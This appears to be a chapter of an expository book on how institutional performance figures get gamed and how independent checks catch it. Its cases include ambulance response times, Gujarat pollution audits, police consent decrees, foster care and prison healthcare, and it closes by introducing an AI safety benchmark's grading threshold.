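A reader who has only the published figures can sometimes detect gaming by looking for bunching, an unusually large number of results just inside a threshold. The table shows part of an invented record for an ambulance service with 1,000 serious calls. The smooth count is an estimate of what the numbers would be without the eight-minute target, based on response times well away from the target.

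| Response time in minutes | Smooth count | Recorded count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 to 7.5 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| 7.5 to 8.0 | 62 | 108 | +46 |
| 8.0 to 8.5 | 58 | 30 | −28 |
| 8.5 to 9.0 | 54 | 36 | −18 |
| 9.0 to 9.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The count just inside the limit is 46 calls higher than expected, and the count just outside it is 46 lower. A count of 62 would typically vary by about eight by chance, so this excess is nearly six times the usual variation. If the service reported reaching 760 of 1,000 calls in time, removing the extra 46 would lower its rate from 76% to 71.4%, below the 75% target.

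The table doesn't show why so many calls were logged at eight minutes. Crews may have hurried, or controllers may have changed the times afterwards. People who write times by hand also tend to use round numbers, so a careful reader would check for similar spikes at five and ten minutes, and for a spike at eight minutes before the target existed. If the spike appeared only once the target was introduced, someone was responding to the target. A separate record, such as the vehicle's satellite tracking, is needed to tell whether they worked faster or edited the log.

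Bunching is also easy to miss in a published average, such as the percentage reached within eight minutes. To see a spike, a reader needs the individual times, or at least counts for short intervals.

A jump in the figure just after a definition changes is another reason for suspicion. The best remedy is to calculate the figure under both definitions for the same period. In the invented example of the wider Category A, the new definition gives 75% and the old one still gives 60%, so the change of definition accounts for the whole improvement. Without both figures, nobody can tell how much of an improvement is real, even if the new definition is sensible. Albuquerque's police created this problem when they narrowed their definition of force in 2025.

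Where an independent measure exists, the gap between it and the official one is often the most useful evidence, especially if the gap is growing. A steady gap may only mean that the two sources define something differently. For an official value $x_t$ and an independent value $y_t$ in year $t$, the relative gap is

$$g_t = \frac{y_t - x_t}{x_t}$$

For European cars, $g_t$ rose from 0.08 to 0.39 while the official figure kept improving. For a simple repair in New York, with the unpaired average as $x_t$ and the paired average as $y_t$, $g_t$ rose from 0.28 to 0.51 in two quarters.

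The independent source has to be free from pressure to report good results, as well as separate from the institution's computers. Patients had nothing to gain by saying they had waited less than four hours. A landlord's survey of tenants who fear eviction would be much weaker evidence, even if an outside firm ran it.

Serious gaming can also occur without these signs. A Volkswagen's laboratory results didn't need to bunch at the limit, no definition had changed, and for years nobody had road measurements to compare with them. Thompson and colleagues found the discrepancy by testing only three cars on the road.

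## Who checks the figure, and what checking finds

Volkswagen did not choose or pay the researchers who put measuring equipment in its cars. But companies that must be audited normally hire the auditor themselves and can hire a different one next time. Anyone designing a check has to decide who picks and pays the checker, whether the checker examines records or the thing the records describe, which cases to examine, and whether anyone will recheck the results. The best evidence on how much these decisions matter comes from western India, where a regulator let four economists change several of them at once for about half the factories in an experiment.

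### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the audits worked. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

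As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the board decertify anyone who filed a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the readings. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factory owners had gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

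The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the board made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges rechecked 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
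- From the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants still under the old system. At those plants, auditors had reported 93% of readings for airborne particles within the legal limit, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the rechecks, only 19% of readings fell in that band, and 59% were above the limit. If the plants had been cleaning up exactly as much as they had to, the rechecks would also have bunched just inside the limit.

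The rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who hasn't measured anything can write down the same safe number for every plant, which hides good plants as well as bad ones.

The table covers all the pollutants together. The figures are approximate, calculated from the regression results of Duflo and colleagues.

| Share of readings | Auditors | Rechecks | Gap |
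|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Within the limit, new system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| Just inside the limit, old system | 37% | 10% | 27 points |
| Just inside the limit, new system | 18% | 9% | 9 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false passes. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year, 15 in the second) and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

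A simple inequality suggests why. Let $b$ be what an auditor gains from a false reading, $q$ the chance that someone rechecks it, and $L$ what the auditor loses if caught. Lying pays when

$$b > qL$$

Under the old system, $L$ was large in principle because an auditor could lose the right to work, but $q$ was close to zero. The rechecks raised $q$ to 0.2, so the loss only had to exceed five times the gain to deter an auditor. Random assignment and central payment reduced $b$, because a plant could no longer reward an auditor by hiring them again. Paying auditors for accuracy increased $L$.

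The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and tentative evidence suggests that auditors also became more truthful at plants still under the old system after a recheck team had visited one of their clients. But the four changes probably depended on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers.

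### Fewer passes and less pollution

About six months after the last audits, a survey measured the plants' actual emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the overall difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

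The share of readings within the limit was 57% under the old system and about 60% under the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts, but a plant that discharges ten times the legal limit can halve its pollution and still be far over it. Those plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its actions against plants just above it.

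Auditors reported passes 83% of the time under the old system and 68% under the new one. An official who judged the reform by that figure would have concluded that it had increased pollution in Gujarat.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the recheckers might eventually collude with the auditors. The board adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, a research funder that supported the study. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary by an exam-coaching company. They bar auditors from projects in which they have a personal, financial or professional interest, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental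 compliance & governance* explains. The adoption of these rules doesn't show whether false passes stayed rare after the researchers left.

### A sheriff's falling score

In an American court case, a closer check can also lower a compliance score even if no one behaved worse that quarter. In 2013 a federal judge, Murray Snow, ruled that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had racially profiled Latino drivers under then-Sheriff Joe Arpaio. Snow has since issued four orders containing 368 requirements, and in 2014 he appointed Robert Warshaw to monitor compliance.

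In 2026 the office's "phase two" compliance rate, which measures practice rather than written policy, fell from 92% to 80% in one quarter, ABC15 reported. ProPublica reported larger falls for two of the orders, from 95% to 70% on one mainly about internal oversight and discipline, and from 88% to 68% on one about the backlog of misconduct investigations.

The scores fell because Warshaw's team had investigated the Professional Standards Bureau, which handles complaints against deputies. The team alleged that senior staff had tried to interfere in discipline to protect employees. When the bureau's commander, Captain Gregory Lugo, resisted, the current sheriff, Jerry Sheridan, put him on leave and referred him for criminal investigation. The monitors concluded that the stated reason for transferring Lugo was a pretext.

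The sheriff's office denied breaking any court order or policy. In a 78-page response, it called the inquiry "speculative" and "improper". It said a sergeant had accused Lugo of tampering with evidence, so sending the case to an outside agency was the only way to avoid a conflict of interest. It said Sheridan's staff had asked Lugo about reviewing some completed cases but had decided to take no further action. It also objected that the monitors had published their findings two weeks before a hearing on whether to end the oversight.

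The outside agency found no evidence of wrongdoing by Lugo, and an investigator hired by the court also cleared him. Their findings make the complaint look weak but don't show why the sheriff acted on it. Sheridan put Lugo on leave in April 2025, long before the scores fell. If the monitors are right, the office was probably getting credit for clean internal discipline while its leaders were interfering with it, and the earlier 95% was too high. If the sheriff is right, the 70% is too low. In either case, the 25-point fall doesn't measure how much the office changed in three months.

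The score on the backlog order fell even though the backlog was shrinking. Duhownik's *Arizona sheriff's office remains under orders to end racial profiling* reports that Lugo had helped to reduce the backlog from more than 2,100 investigations in November 2022 to 371 by May 2026, and that it was below 300 by the end of July.

### Half the traffic stops

To argue that profiling was over, the county cited studies in which the sheriff's office compared how long deputies held Latino and white drivers and found only small differences that could be due to chance. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge rejects bid to release Arizona sheriff's office from supervision* (2026) reports that Judge Snow rejected this argument in September 2026. The office had left out the longest stops, including those involving suspected drunk drivers or a language barrier. The excluded stops made up at least half of the total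 in 2024 and 2025.

An expert for the drivers who brought the case analyzed all the stops from 2023 and 2024 and found that deputies held Latino drivers 4.7 minutes longer on average.

Excluding some long stops can be justified, because testing for alcohol takes time whoever the driver is, and a group with more of these stops will have a longer average even without prejudice. But excluding stops with a language barrier removes a group that must be heavily Latino in Maricopa County, along with any delay that deputies caused for no good reason. A fairer study would keep every stop and compare drivers within each type of stop, such as drunk-driving stops.

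The difference the expert found doesn't prove discrimination either, as Snow accepted, but he put the burden of explaining it on the county. ProPublica's *Judge Denies Efforts to End Oversight of Maricopa County Sheriff's Office* reports that the expert also found Latino drivers about 2.5 times as likely as white drivers to be searched, a gap that is harder to attribute to slow conversations.

### Missing cases of abuse

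Mississippi's child protection agency runs its foster care under a settlement of a 2004 lawsuit. Its monitor, Public Catalyst, is one that both sides agreed on, according to a 2021 court order published by the Mississippi Department of Child Protection Services. In July 2026 the monitor reported that the agency had met 22 of 107 applicable measures during most of 2025, as Mississippi Today recounts. (Another account, by Jackson, in *Mississippi monitor warns foster children remain at risk*, gives about 20 of 113, apparently counting some commitments that didn't apply.)

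The agency had given the monitor too little information to judge compliance with twelve measures. Even if it had met all twelve, its total would have been only 34.

The agency had counted between 25 and 30 incidents of abuse or neglect of children in its care. The monitor found at least 18 more that should have been counted, so the agency had missed more than a third. In a random sample of the agency's investigations, the available evidence supported only 82% of the conclusions. One foster mother was reported four times in 18 months for physical and verbal abuse. The agency found every allegation unsubstantiated, though its own caseworkers had at least once recorded enough evidence to justify bringing in professionals.

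These records, like the complaint files in Albuquerque, covered only reported abuse, so the true number of victims is probably higher than the monitor's count.

Agencies sometimes report figures that make them look bad. Mississippi's own data showed caseworkers making fewer than half of their required visits to children, foster parents and birth families. A missed visit is easy to count and the agency could plausibly blame it on staffing, whereas abuse by a foster parent it chose is more embarrassing to record.

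The overall score also left out some improvement. According to the Jackson Free Press, an earlier monitor's report had found that the agency met 37 of 113 standards, so the share had fallen from about a third to a fifth. But the maltreatment rate had improved since the last full report in 2020, and more caseworkers had manageable caseloads. The maltreatment rate was still more than twice what the settlement allowed, so the agency got no credit for the improvement.

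### Counting beds in Los Angeles

In 2020 the LA Alliance for Human Rights sued the city and county of Los Angeles over homelessness. The city and county settled separately. The county has to provide services such as mental health care, addiction treatment and outreach, and the city is responsible for housing people and reducing encampments. Judge David Carter oversees both agreements.

The Daily Journal's *Judge's monitor cites progress, but unreliable homelessness data* (2026) describes the 31 March 2026 report by the special master in the county's case, retired judge Thomas Goethals. The county said it had passed its target of 1,800 new treatment beds by December 2025 and was on course for 3,000 a year later. Goethals accepted that it was making progress, but asked how anyone could confirm the numbers without visiting every location and interviewing administrators and residents.

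He was also puzzled that 44 outreach teams, working in areas full of homeless people, had produced only 57 successful referrals to the county's health department in three months. That is about one per team every ten weeks. He wrote that either the teams were referring far too few people or the statistics were unreliable. The county's lawyer replied that the county had offered transparent data that others could verify.

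Goethals wouldn't have to visit every bed. If a share $p$ of the beds on the county's list don't exist, the chance that a random sample of $n$ beds includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of the beds are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing bed. The sample can't measure the problem precisely. If inspectors found 57 of the 60 beds, the true share could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. But the court could use the result to decide whether to look harder, and two people could probably finish the visits in a few weeks. The inspectors have to choose the beds themselves from a complete list with addresses and arrive without much warning. Goethals asked the county for documentation detailed enough for independent validation, and that documentation would supply the list.

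In the city's case, Carter had found an interim breach of the settlement because of deficient data and reporting, and appointed a monitor to verify the numbers. The city appealed against the appointment. At the beginning of April 2026 the appeal was still undecided and the verification was on hold because of it, whereas the county's critics could at least cite Goethals's doubts.

### What Facebook's assessor certified

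In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The order required the company to run a privacy programme and have it independently assessed every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for the assessments.

PwC concluded in its report for the two years to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. During those two years, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data that a developer had taken from Facebook through a personality quiz. The quiz collected information about the friends of people who took it, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Most of the collection happened in 2014,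 before the period the report covered, but Facebook learned of the transfer during that period, from a newspaper article in December 2015. The public learned the scale in March 2018.

PwC could reach its conclusion without falsifying anything because it was assessing an assertion by Facebook's management that the company's controls were effective. It judged whether that assertion was fair by interviewing staff, reading documents and testing some of the controls that management had described. Suppose one control is that app developers must agree to a policy against selling users' data. An assessor can pass the control after reading the policy and confirming that a sample of developers accepted it. Finding out whether a developer had sold the data anyway would take different work, such as tracing what particular apps had collected and where the data went.

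That is the smoke alarm problem again, except that here the landlord also wrote the list of things to test.

In July 2019 the FTC announced a new $5 billion settlement with Facebook, which a court approved the following April. The settlement requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and not to rely primarily on statements from Facebook's management. The FTC can approve or remove an assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. Facebook must also tell the assessor and the FTC about any incident in which someone improperly obtains the data of 500 or more users. Facebook still pays for the assessment. Legislators who require audits of AI developers also have to decide what evidence auditors must gather, who can dismiss them and who pays them.

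In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. The company rejected the FTC's accusations. A bad report after several good ones could mean that the new method was better at finding problems, but the assessor was also judging a larger set of requirements.

### What a monitor costs and gains

Institutions under oversight complain that monitors are expensive and have an incentive to keep finding faults. WTTW News put the cost of Chicago's monitors at $28.6 million over seven years. The Phoenix New Times reported that Thomas Galvin, then chairman of Maricopa County's board of supervisors, said residents were "absolutely not" any safer because of the monitor. The county puts the total cost of complying at $350 million.

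Warshaw's team audited the sheriff's accounts and concluded in October 2025 that the office had inflated or wrongly attributed about 72% of its settlement-related expenses. If that share applies to the $226 million that Duhownik says the county claims to have spent since 2014, the reforms cost only about $63 million. Warshaw's job as monitor was in danger partly because of those costs, although Duhownik calls the audit independent. Warshaw's figures may be correct, but it would have been wiser to have someone else do the audit.

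The worry about incentives is sound in principle. A Gujarat auditor earned repeat business by passing factories, whereas a monitor who is paid until the court is satisfied can earn more by failing a police department. But the record doesn't show monitors doing this consistently. Albuquerque's monitor ended his own job by reporting full compliance, and Chicago's gave the city full marks on promoting trust when the attorney general's office wanted stronger evidence. Shortly before the disputed inquiry, Warshaw had rated the sheriff's office at 95% on internal oversight, a score that seems unlikely to prolong a contract. The sheriff could answer that the score fell sharply just when the county was asking the judge to end it.

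A judge can weigh arguments like these but can't easily tell which score is right. A court would do better to follow the Gujarat design than to trust either side. It could set the monitor's fee in advance, so that the monitor would not earn more by finding more faults, and have a second team rate a random sample of the same requirements without seeing the monitor's ratings. If the two often disagreed, the court would know that the score depended on who was scoring. A recheck might also have caught the inflated count of police shootings in the Albuquerque monitor's reports.

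This would add to the cost, but checking need not be the expensive part. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new audit system cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of what factories spent on cleaning up, and brought benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. Besides taking samples, police and foster-care monitors review policies, attend meetings and advise on training. A court that wanted to save money could cut some of that other work before cutting visits and rechecks.

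The Mississippi Attorney General's Office's *AG Fitch Announces Filing to End Court Control Over Child Welfare* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the state goes further, arguing that the lawsuit takes time and resources away from running a competent system. The state has had a partial trial of lighter oversight. In 2021 both sides agreed that the agency couldn't comply and needed a period of rebuilding, and the monitor published no full report for the next five years. Staffing improved and the rate of maltreatment fell, which supports the state's case a little. But the agency missed at least 18 incidents of abuse or neglect in its latest count, and the court learned of them only when the monitor started checking again.

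## How courts decide that a settlement has been satisfied

Mississippi can ask to leave its foster-care settlement despite missing most of its measures, because a judge may end an order for reasons other than full compliance. The conditions for release affect behavior long before anyone files a motion, since a city or state under an order tends to put its money and best staff into meeting them. A city that only has to complete a list of tasks will complete them, but one that needs two good years in a row must also attend to what officers do after training. The lawyers who draft a decree's termination terms therefore help decide what its headline figure will be and how hard people will try to raise it.

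### The legal tests

The doctrine of substantial compliance comes from contract law, where it protects a builder who finishes a house but hangs one door the wrong way. A federal appeals court applied it to consent decrees in *Joseph A. v. New Mexico Department of Human Services* (1995). The court held that the test is whether the defendant "frustrated the purpose of the consent decree", meaning its essential requirements.

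When an agreement lists the steps a defendant must take, the defendant has to take those steps, so a judge looks for the agreement's purpose mostly in that list. In practice, the inquiry is narrower than asking whether people are safer.

A defendant that hasn't complied can still ask a court to change or end the order under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, for instance because an unforeseen obstacle has made the order unworkable, and that the proposed change fits the new circumstances. Inconvenience is not enough, and a party that anticipated the difficulty when it signed has a "heavy burden".

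*Horne v. Flores* (2009), about how Arizona taught pupils who were learning English, is more favorable to defendants. The Supreme Court held that a judge should end an order once the defendant has achieved the order's objective and put a "durable remedy" in place. Lower courts take this to mean that the defendant now obeys the federal law it broke and would continue to do so without supervision. The Court worried that long decrees keep old policies in place, bind new officials to their predecessors' promises and take budget decisions away from elected governments.

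The two lines of reasoning can conflict. Under *Horne*, a court might release a city that has not met many of its decree's requirements, because its residents' federal rights are secure. A judge who applied only *Joseph A.* might release a state that had met every requirement without asking whether anyone's rights were secure.

### Twelve actions in New Mexico

Twenty-one people with developmental disabilities who lived in two New Mexico institutions sued the state in 1987. In 1990 a judge found that the state had violated residents' rights, including the rights to safe conditions and minimally adequate medical care, and gave the state until September 1991 to correct the deficiencies. It missed that deadline. By 1997 it had closed both institutions and moved the residents into community services, and it agreed to reach a certain score in a yearly audit of those services for four years. It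 missed the deadlines in that agreement too. In 2005 it agreed to take more than 100 further actions by 2007, and it missed that deadline as well.

In 2019 the two sides in *Jackson v. Los Lunas* replaced all of this with twelve actions, which the state was supposed to complete within 18 months. The case would end once the state had completed them.

One action required timely and adequate investigations of reported abuse, neglect or exploitation. Reviewers scored each investigation on process and quality, weighted equally, and an average of 90% counted as compliance. The state averaged 91% in the first quarter that counted and asked the court to stop overseeing that action. The residents' lawyers objected that one quarter was too short, that the scoring tool didn't cover plans to correct what had gone wrong, and that an average hides bad investigations.

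The residents' lawyers were right that an average can hide a serious failure. Nine investigations at 95% and one at 50% average 90.5%, and the one at 50% could be the one in which somebody was being hurt. But the parties had spent three years refining the tool and had agreed on the threshold together. In a 2020 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico ruled that the lawyers "cannot now change the criteria", and granted the state's request. The ruling is hard to fault as a reading of a contract, but an outsider can learn much less from it about how well the state protected people from abuse.

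The length of the test matters as well. Suppose an agency's true average is 88%, below the threshold, and its quarterly scores typically stray from that by about three points. It has roughly a one in four chance of reaching 90% in any given quarter. If $p$ is that chance, the probability of passing at least once in six quarters is

$$1-(1-p)^6$$

and the probability of passing four quarters in a row at some point in those six is

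$$p^4(3-2p)$$

The table compares this agency with one whose true average is 92%.

| True average | Passes at least one quarter in six | Passes four in a row within six |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 83% | 1% |
| 92% | over 99% | 47% |

A defendant that can choose its best quarter will probably be released from supervision even if its work isn't good enough. The longer test prevents this, but more often than not it also keeps a good agency under supervision. New Mexico used the first available quarter rather than choosing its best. The state still had to do the work properly until the whole settlement ended, but it no longer had to report on it, so a decline would have been harder to notice.

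The state moved to dismiss the entire case in December 2020. The residents' side argued that the state had not shown sustained compliance with six of the twelve actions. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Metxico granted the motion, 34 months after approving an 18-month settlement. The parties had drafted the settlement to end on a finite list of actions, but before dismissing the case the court still asked whether the state had shown sustained compliance, whether the violations found in 1990 were still occurring, and whether a durable remedy was in place. It also considered whether the state could substantially comply without completing every action.

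### Cleveland asks to leave

Cleveland's police decree sets stricter conditions for termination. Under paragraph 401, the city must be in "substantial and effective compliance" for one year on searches and seizures and for two consecutive years on everything else. It can show this either by meeting all the "material requirements" or by demonstrating sustained improvement in constitutional policing on the decree's outcome measures.

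In February 2026 the city and the Justice Department asked Judge Solomon Oliver to end the decree. Their *Joint Motion to Terminate Settlement Agreement* (2026) relied mainly on the decree's sections on force, people in mental health crisis, and searches. WVXU's *Cleveland files motion to terminate federal consent decree* (2026) reports that the monitor's team reviewed 272 uses of force and found 97% of them necessary, proportional and reasonable. Complaints about force fell by 55% between 2018 and 2024, and injuries to officers fell by 40%. These figures are good evidence because they measure the danger much more directly than a count of written policies does. The parties argued that the other sections, such as community engagement and supervision, went beyond what the Fourth Amendment requires, so a court should not enforce them once the constitutional problem was solved.

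Oliver refused on 8 May. In his *Order* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, he found nothing in the agreement suggesting that only three sections were material. The Justice Department's own investigation had traced excessive force to weak supervision, poor investigation of complaints and a lack of community policing. He also found that the city had not reached the required grade throughout any of its three chosen sections, and that the parties had made no argument about the one-year and two-year periods.

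The table is calculated from the ratings in his order. As in Chicago, the result depends on which grade a reader counts. "General compliance" is the second-highest grade, and only the highest counts towards ending the decree.

| Section | Paragraphs | General compliance or better | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | 84 | 87% | 26% |
| Crisis intervention | 29 | 100% | 28% |
| Searches and seizures | 15 | 7% | 0% |
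| Everything else | 198 | 30% | 12% |
| All sections | 326 | 50% | 16% |

The 16% figure is partly unfair to Cleveland because it also reflects how many paragraphs the monitoring team had assessed. The team awards the highest grade only after a formal assessment, and it began publishing those assessments in 2025. It had not yet assessed 152 of the 326 paragraphs, so the police could not have received the top grade on those, however well they performed. But the lower, informal ratings for those paragraphs don't help the city much, since 46% of them were in partial compliance or none.

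Both sides also used the same finding about pat-downs. The motion cited the 85% of pat-downs that officers had based on reasonable suspicion that the person was armed and dangerous. Oliver cited the other 15% as a sign of a "systemic problem", whether officers had lacked a reason or had failed to write one down and no supervisor had noticed. Nobody had agreed in advance what share would be good enough, so neither reading is wrong.

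The city's police recorded 3,893 community engagement activities in the second half of 2025, but the monitor had no data on their results. The office that investigates residents' complaints cut its average investigation time from 256 days to 85 in a year. This was a real achievement, but over the same period a backlog grew at the board that hears the cases afterwards.

Oliver's best argument for waiting was Cleveland's own history. The city had made an earlier agreement with the Justice Department over its police officers' use of force. The department found in 2005 that the city had complied, and ended the agreement about a year after it began. In November 2012 more than 100 officers joined a car chase, and 13 of them fired 137 shots at two unarmed people, killing both. When investigators returned in 2013, they found that many of the old faults remained. This doesn't prove that longer supervision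 would have prevented those deaths, and the earlier agreement was voluntary, with no court to enforce it. But it does show that a city can be found in compliance and then relapse if nobody checks whether the changes last. The monitor had recently seen a smaller example, when the board that reviews officers' use of force became less rigorous after a change of leadership.

Oliver was less persuasive on the city's alternative request under Rule 60(b)(5). The parties relied on *Horne*, but he applied *Rufo* and reasoned that the police improvements were what the decree expected, so they were not a change of circumstances that justified early release. Taken literally, that means a city can never earn early release by succeeding at what it promised, and has to finish the decree instead. A judge who gave more weight to *Horne* would have spent longer on whether Cleveland's police were still breaking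 federal law, and the 97% figure would have counted for more.

The plaintiff had joined the city's motion, so nobody in the courtroom was there to argue against it. Oliver also declined a brief from the Cleveland Community Police Commission, a city oversight body that publicly opposed ending the decree. That left the monitor's record as the main evidence against the motion. Law professor Jonathan Witmer-Rich described the arrangement to Signal Cleveland as a "three-legged stool", in which the city, the Justice Department and the judge play independent roles. President Trump has said that he wants police decrees to end, but Mayor Justin Bibb said the city's motion had nothing to do with political pressure. Bibb also said that Cleveland was "in no way" declaring its mission accomplished, and that it was time for local control. In Albuquerque, the judge granted a joint request similar to Cleveland's.

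Judge Oliver first extended the Cleveland police decree in October 2022 (Associated Press, *Judge extends Cleveland police reform deal for 2 more years*, 2022). He has since extended it again, over the objections of both the city and the Justice Department, in a two-page decision that keeps the police under supervision until at least October 2028 (News 5 Cleveland, *Judge rules federal oversight of Cleveland must continue for two more years*).

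### Arizona's prisons

Arizona prisoners sued in 2012, alleging medical and mental health care so poor that it injured and killed people. In 2014 the state settled and agreed to more than 100 performance measures. It failed many of them and patients suffered, so this is not an example of harm occurring despite compliance.

For years the court tried to enforce the measures themselves. In 2018 a magistrate judge, David Duncan, held the state in contempt and fined it $1.4 million after finding that its private contractor had not delivered what the settlement required. He wrote that the state was "missing the mark after four years of trying to get it right". The state appealed and lost, as Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit Upholds Contempt Order Over Arizona's Shoddy Prisoner Care* reports. Duncan's successor on the case, Judge Roslyn Silver, fined the state another $1.1 million in 2021.

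Paying fines of this size may have been cheaper than complying. In 2026 Governor Katie Hobbs asked for an extra $108 million for one year of prison health care to help meet the court's orders. That is more than 40 times the two fines combined.

In July 2021 Silver threw out the settlement because of what she called the state's "pervasive material breaches", according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Judge looking for swift appointment of new state prison healthcare receiver* (2026). At a 15-day trial later that year, the prisoners' lawyers therefore had to show that the care was unconstitutional, rather than that the state had missed its measures. In 2022 Silver ruled that the care was "plainly, grossly inadequate" and that officials had been deliberately indifferent to the risk. In 2023 she ordered the state to fix it.

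On 19 February 2026, the judge put Arizona's prison health care into receivership, which means an outsider runs it instead of the state. She found that her milder methods had "not only failed completely" but that continuing them would be indulgent (order quoted in Reason's *Judge Orders Takeover of Arizona Prison Health Care*, 2026). In July she appointed as receiver Annette Chambers-Smith, a former head of Ohio's prisons whom Arizona had nominated, and gave her power over staff, contracts and budgets for the care of more than 25,000 people.

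The July order listed "data collection and reporting failures" among the system's faults, alongside understaffing and the use of nurses for patients who needed doctors. Those failures make all the prison system's figures about its own care weaker evidence, including the favorable ones. Even accurate figures could miss serious failures of care. Davis Vanguard's *Federal Judge Orders Receivership of Arizona Prisons over Health Care Failures* (2026) quotes one of the prisoners' lawyers on a patient whose untreated infection spread to his spine and brain after medical staff had repeatedly dismissed him. Under a measure that counted only whether staff saw patients promptly, each of those visits could have counted as a success. Nobody knows whether meeting all the measures would have produced constitutional care, because Arizona never met them all.

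The state's lawyers conceded that care still falls short of what the 2023 order requires. But they told the appeals court that the prison system had more than doubled its health spending and increased its health staff by over 50%, and that Silver had ignored this progress (Arizona Daily Star's *Court nixes AZ's bid to delay takeover of prison health care*). They also raised a fair point about consistency, that she had allowed the state three years to comply with her order but was giving the receiver five. A prison needs money and staff to provide care, but increases in either don't show that patients received it.

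The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, at first refused to delay the takeover, and so did the Supreme Court. On 16 October, three days before Chambers-Smith was due to take charge, the Ninth Circuit partly reversed course. It let her prepare a plan but left the state's prison director in control until it could hear argument, scheduled for 7 December 2026. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Appeals court postpones takeover of Arizona prisons' health care*, the judges reasoned that the state had raised "serious questions" about whether a takeover is the least intrusive means of correcting violations, which federal law requires in prison cases. They recognised Arizona's interest in running its own prisons, but also wrote that denying a prisoner adequate medical care is irreparable harm.

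Silver wrote that she would return control to the state once a court finds that the violations have been remedied and the unconstitutional care has stopped. If the receivership survives, reaching a set percentage will therefore not end it. Correctional News' *Federal Judge Appoints Receiver to Oversee Healthcare in Arizona Prisons* (2026) adds that the receiver's plan must explain how to measure progress, so after 14 years the measures still have to be chosen.

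### In defence of a list

A defendant deserves to know what it has to do. The residents' lawyers in New Mexico had real worries about the 90% average, but if they could have added a new test each time the state passed the old one, the state would have had little reason to settle or try to comply. Exact terms also limit the discretion of judges and monitors, which is one reason courts count obligations.

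The democratic argument is stronger than the plaintiffs' sympathisers may think. A mayor who signs a decree commits later mayors, and residents who dislike the policy can't vote it out. Bibb took office more than six years after Cleveland signed. In Arizona, legislators passed a budget without the extra money for prison health care, and the governor vetoed it. A receiver who can set that budget is, to some extent, settling an argument between elected officials. But prisoners usually can't vote, and constitutional rights exist partly to protect people whom voters would neglect. The objection is therefore strongest against terms that go well beyond what the law requires, and weakest in a case like Arizona's, where a judge found after a trial that the state was violating the Constitution.

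People also work harder when they can see an end date, and ending oversight frees money for nurses or training that would otherwise go to lawyers and monitors. But a finite list of reforms doesn't guarantee a quick exit. Police in Oakland, California, had 51 reforms to complete, and a judge released them from oversight in September 2026, after 23 years (Associated Press' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland Police Department after 23 years* (2026)).

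These arguments favor exact terms, which can cover more than paperwork. Cleveland's decree came close by offering an alternative exit for "sustained and continuing improvement" on outcome measures, but it set no number, and Oliver found too little data to apply it. The parties could have written instead that the search section would end once independent reviewers had found a stated reason for at least 95% of sampled pat-downs in four consecutive quarters. The city would have known exactly what it needed to do, and that threshold would have settled the argument over 85% and 15%. Officers could still learn to write better reasons without making better searches, so the reviewers would need to compare a sample of reports with body-camera video.

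## What an AI safety benchmark score measures

Nobody in Cleveland had agreed in advance what share of justified pat-downs would be good enough, but MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers, set such a threshold for chatbots. On its AILuminate safety benchmark, a chatbot earns the top grade, Excellent, if no more than 0.1% of its answers break the benchmark's rules. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the association has tested 109 models with the AILuminate family of benchmarks.

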